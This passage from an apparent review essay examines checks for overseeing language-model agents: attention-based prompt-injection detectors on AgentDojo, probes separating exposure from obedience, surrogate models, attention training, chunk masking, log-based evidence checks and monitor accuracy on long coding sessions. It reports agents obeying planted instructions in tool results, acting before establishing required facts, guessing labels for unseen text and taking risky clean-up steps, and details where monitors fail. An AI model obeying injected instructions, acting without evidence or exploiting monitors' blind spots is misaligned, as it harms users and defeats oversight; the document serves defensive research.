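The selected heads did not transfer to AgentDojo, and no threshold could have transferred either. With an AUROC of 0.57, changing the threshold mostly trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to the long, structured tool results, which are very different from the short texts that Hung and colleagues used.

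Selecting new heads from AgentDojo hardly helped Attention Tracker, because the method keeps only heads that attend less to the user's task during an attack. In Qwen2 1.5B, 42% of heads attended more to the task when a tool result contained a planted instruction, and Attention Tracker discards all of them. The weighted version can use these heads, which probably explains much of its lead.

But that lead depends on having training examples from the same setting. The weighted version reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when it was trained on any of the other datasets. The AgentDojo data contained just 51 cases, so the 0.94 is a rough estimate.

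Attention transferred better to new datasets than the models' internal vectors did. Kawasaki and Lee also trained classifiers on those vectors, and tested every method on datasets it had not seen in training. Over the twelve pairings, the internal vectors averaged 0.58, Attention Tracker 0.75 and the weighted heads 0.79. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that attention weights contain less information about particular words, so a classifier has less to overfit.

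### Reading an instruction and obeying it

All these AUROC scores measure whether a detector can tell that someone planted an instruction, not whether the agent obeyed it. AgentWatcher has the same limitation. In one example from Wang and colleagues, it raised an alarm over a planted request to transfer money, although the agent was only looking up a date. That alarm is useful, but it doesn't show that the instruction influenced the agent.

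*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes exposure, where the planted instruction is in the input, from commitment, where the model goes on to call a tool the attacker wanted. Qwen2.5 7B chose its next action in 280 AgentDojo cases. Of these, 40 had no attack, 99 had a planted instruction that the model did not obey, and 141 had one that it obeyed.

Sinha trained probes on the model's internal vectors, not its attention weights, to distinguish the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. One probe flagged all 141 before the model acted, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model resisted the attack and 18 of the 40 cases without an attack. Its AUROC was 1.000 for detecting exposure to an attack but only 0.672 for predicting which exposed cases would turn unsafe.

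Training only on exposed cases gave much better predictions, with an AUROC of 0.853 for the best probe. A classifier that counted words and word pairs in the visible text did just as well, at 0.855. When Sinha kept cases with the same user task together, so that neither was tested on a task it had seen in training, the probe's score fell to 0.795 and the text classifier's to 0.780. The internal vectors therefore gave little or no advantage over the text for predicting commitment.

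The model did not predict its own behaviour well either. Its estimates of how likely it was to comply scored only 0.615, although it detected exposure almost perfectly.

A check that measures attention to a planted instruction could easily have the same fault as the first probe, because a model may need to attend to an instruction to reject it. Its developers would have to test it on cases where the model read the instruction and resisted it. Even then, the scores would be upper limits because, as Sinha acknowledges, such detectors are likely to do worse against attackers who know about them.

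### Models with hidden weights

Many agents run on closed models, whose developers don't show users the attention weights. Outsiders can only read the attention weights of an open model and hope the closed one works the same way.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how well one model can stand in for another. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and measured how far each removal shifted a model's preference between yes and no. They then calculated the share of the variation in one model's shifts that another's explained, where 1 is perfect agreement. The median over all pairs of models was 0.45, and among the open models it was 0.40. Repeating the measurement on the same model gave at least 0.91, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement between models. For single words instead of sentences,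 the median fell to 0.17.

The models agreed more on the answers themselves, with a median of 0.72. Two models can therefore give the same answer for different reasons, and a stand-in that reproduces an agent's decisions may be a poor guide to what those decisions depended on.

Attention patterns agreed most closely, with a median of 0.90 among the open models. But attention explained less than 1% of the variation in the effect of removing a sentence. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that attention, the most stable internal signal, predicts causal effects poorly.

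Their comparison puts attention at a disadvantage, however. A removal can shift the preference towards yes or towards no, but attention weights can't be negative, so even ideal weights couldn't predict the direction of a shift. AT2 learns how much each attention head should count, whereas they combined heads without this step. The result is strong evidence against using the simple check on a stand-in, but weaker evidence against attention in general.

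A stand-in model is more useful when one sentence clearly decides the answer. Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from Qwen2.5 14B's input to guess which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of questions where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question and 29% for chance. In the other two thirds, the guess was right 47% of the time.

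AgentWatcher uses the attention weights of a stand-in model, Llama 3.1 8B, to select text that may have led to GPT-4o-mini's actions. Replacing Llama with either of two Qwen models hardly changed the results. The stand-in probably finds text related to the action, which most capable models can recognise. A second model can then judge that text, but the selection doesn't show what GPT-4o-mini relied on.

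The company that runs a closed model can read its attention weights, but storing them takes a lot of memory. Fast implementations of attention compute the weights in small blocks and discard them. When Kawasaki and Lee made their software keep the weights, peak memory rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of only 2,048 tokens. The number of weights grows with the square of the input's length. One model they tested has 336 heads, so an input of 100,000 tokens would produce about 3.4 trillion weights.

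Much of this overhead is avoidable, because a check rarely needs all the attention weights. In the same example, the last token's weights would number about 34 million. AT2 recomputes the weights it needs in less than half the time of a forward pass. In hybrid models, though, the layers that keep a running summary have no attention weights to recover.

### Training attention towards the evidence

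If models attended more reliably to evidence, attention might become a better measure of whether they use it. In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method called EASE to train visual question-answering models to attend more reliably.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers, including lucky guesses. EASE adds a penalty when attention goes to the wrong part of the image:

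```
total loss  =  loss from the reward  +  0.001 × KL( attention over the image ‖ target )
```

KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. The target puts most of its weight on the regions of the training images that other models had marked as containing the evidence. The attention is averaged over the heads of a single layer, about two thirds of the way up the model. The penalty applies only when the model answers correctly, because a wrong answer is a poor example of where to look.

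Training with the penalty raised average scores across three models by 2.5 to 3.1 points compared with the same training without it. Targets placed in the wrong regions made results worse than using no penalty, so the gain came from attending to the right places and not just from concentrating attention.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the trained model relied on the evidence more or only attended to it more. They hid the evidence in 1,000 new images and, separately, blocked the trained layer's attention to it. The table shows Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy in percent.

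| Change | Without the attention penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Evidence masked | 19.6 | 10.9 |
| Equal area elsewhere masked | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Attention to the evidence blocked in the trained layer | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Equal attention elsewhere blocked | 77.6 | 80.5 |

The difference between the effects of masking the evidence and masking an equal area elsewhere grew from 53.8 to 65.2 points. So on average, the training increased both attention to the evidence and reliance on it.

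The last two rows give less reason to trust the trained layer's attention as a measure of reliance. Blocking its attention to the evidence lowered the model's score by about 8 points, while masking the evidence lowered it by 71, so most of the evidence's effect must reach the answer by other routes. In principle, training could shift this layer's attention onto the evidence without changing those routes. The heat map would then look better, but the model would rely on the evidence no more than before. Hu and colleagues say their attention measurements are not a complete causal measure.

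Pruthi and colleagues trained smaller models that gave little attention to words they relied on. After any training on attention, a high weight in the trained layer is partly a result of that training, so it is less informative to a monitor that reads that layer. A developer who trains on attention should keep some other measure out of the training, as Hu and colleagues did with masking.

### Restricting what the model can read

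A system can limit what a model is able to read, instead of inferring from attention weights what it read. Ho and colleagues developed such a method to save computation. They divide a long input into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens, and the model specifies in its output which chunks to attend to. In global mode it can attend to all of them, in focus mode only to the ones it lists, and in local mode to none. The software enforces each choice with a mask. The question and the model's answer so far stay visible in every mode.

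Ho and colleagues used models without extra training. Over 15 tasks with long inputs, accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Gemma 4 31B and 2.1 points for Qwen3.6 27B. On questions that require combining several parts of the input, it fell by 2.5 and 4.8 points, respectively. Small models often failed to follow the format, and the smallest Gemma kept only 29% of its normal accuracy.

The output also shows an overseer what the model could access. In one case, the model had to classify 50 hotel reviews and labelled all of them in local mode, when it could see only the ends of the last two reviews. An overseer can tell from the output, without analysing attention, that most of those labels were guesses.

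The guarantee has gaps. Gemma wrote about a quarter of its tokens in global mode, and those tokens remained visible later. Ho and colleagues also suspect that visible tokens carry some information about the masked chunks, because the model processed the complete input before answering. The mask covers only full-attention layers, so a hybrid model would also still have access to its running summary. For an important action, an overseer could close these gaps by starting a new run with only the chunks the model named and checking whether the model chooses the same action.

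Even a perfect mask would show only which documents the agent could access, not whether it used them. In the refund example, the agent could name the policy, attend to nothing else and still decide from memory.

### Checks on the visible record

An overseer can answer some questions without access to the model. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, checked agents using only a log of what they looked up and did. For each of 656 test cases, they specified in advance which facts an agent must establish before it acts. A program compared the log with this list. It also checked that each fact concerned the right thing, so reading that one charge was $49.99 didn't establish the amount of another charge, even if the two amounts matched.

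They tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two software set-ups. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to say whether to allow them. When it had to gather the evidence and act itself, it completed 60.3% of single-action tasks correctly.

The agents' main problem was acting too early. In 37 to 67% of the runs where an agent attempted an action, depending on the set-up, it did so before establishing the required facts. Once it had the facts, it acted correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten set-ups. A heat map would add nothing when an agent acts too early, because the log already shows that it had not established the facts.

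Lin and colleagues also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and retested three set-ups. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than before, so the record influenced them. But they still acted in 66 runs, about half of the total, and in 65 of those they had queried the tool that should have returned the record.

Explicitly warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect. Oddly, the agents became more cautious when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record. They acted in 6, 10 and 6 of 43 cases, down from 23, 20 and 23.

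A log can show that an agent received a warning and acted anyway, but Lin and colleagues note that it can't show what the model relied on internally. Someone also has to list the required facts for each kind of task, which is practical for refunds but much harder for open-ended research.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied more open-ended work, using 100 real coding-agent sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, such as a clean-up step that risked deleting saved data. Monitors read an average of 54,000 tokens, covering the record up to the objection, and had to identify the disputed decision and the evidence for it.

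Eight language models served as monitors and cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55% of sessions when they read the plain record. Sun and colleagues then used fixed rules, without a language model, to group the record into requests, actions and responses, with links to the original text. This raised the range to 37 to 61%. The monitors also did worse on long records. For three of them, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third, where the grouping recovered about 11 points.

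So monitors that read text miss a lot too, especially in long records, where overseers need them most. Attention might therefore help select what a monitor should read, as in AgentWatcher. But the rules that Sun and colleagues used do a similar job and work on closed models.

### How many alarms are right

The value of any check also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 200 of an agent's 10,000 answers (2%) are ungrounded, and a check catches 80% of these but raises false alarms on 10% of the other 9,800.

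| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 160 | 40 |
| Grounded | 980 | 8,820 |

Only 160 of the check's 1,140 flags (14%) are correct. With about six false alarms for every real problem, reviewers may well stop taking the flags seriously.

This example assumes a very good check. Its error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93 if the scores of grounded and ungrounded answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Many of the hallucination detectors described earlier scored between 0.65 and 0.85. At an AUROC of 0.75 and the same 10% false alarm rate, a check would catch only about 37% of the ungrounded answers, and 7% of its flags would be correct.

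False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because agents take many steps. If a check runs at each of 50 steps, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt more than 99% of faultless runs. With a 1% chance, it would still interrupt about 39%.

### A first filter or false assurance

The argument for attention is that false alarms do little harm if a more reliable test then checks them. In the example with 10,000 answers, testing every answer with 32 removals would take 320,000 runs of the model, while testing only the flagged ones takes 36,480. If this second test catches 90% of the ungrounded answers among them and wrongly flags 5% of the grounded ones, 193 answers stay flagged, 144 of them (75%) correctly. Reviewers could read that many. Attention can also point reviewers to text they would not have thought to check, such as a forum post that the agent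 read but didn't cite.

The AgentDojo results show that this works only if someone has calibrated the first check for the model and the kind of task. It also misses the 40 ungrounded answers that the first check passed, because only flagged answers get the second test.

People who think attention creates false assurance are worried about those 40. An answer that passes the check has a 0.5% chance of being ungrounded instead of 2%. But the check's misses are unlikely to be random, and will tend to be cases where the model attended to the right passage and misread it, or recalled the answer and attended to text that matched. In the refund example, they would include every refusal based on the incomplete note. If the agent handles thousands of similar complaints, it can repeat the same mistake and pass the check each time.

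A passed attention check, such as a heat map centred on the right clause, may also make a reviewer less likely to open the policy, even though reading it beside the note would reveal the missing exception. Saving a little effort with an attention check is therefore a poor reason to skip a removal test or a human reading before an action that is hard to undo, such as a large payment.

For routine decisions, I would be wrong to treat either argument as decisive without knowing what the misses look like.

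Reviewers can find out what the check misses by reading a random sample of the answers that passed. In this example, a sample of 500 would contain only two or three ungrounded answers, but those would show what kind of mistake gets through.
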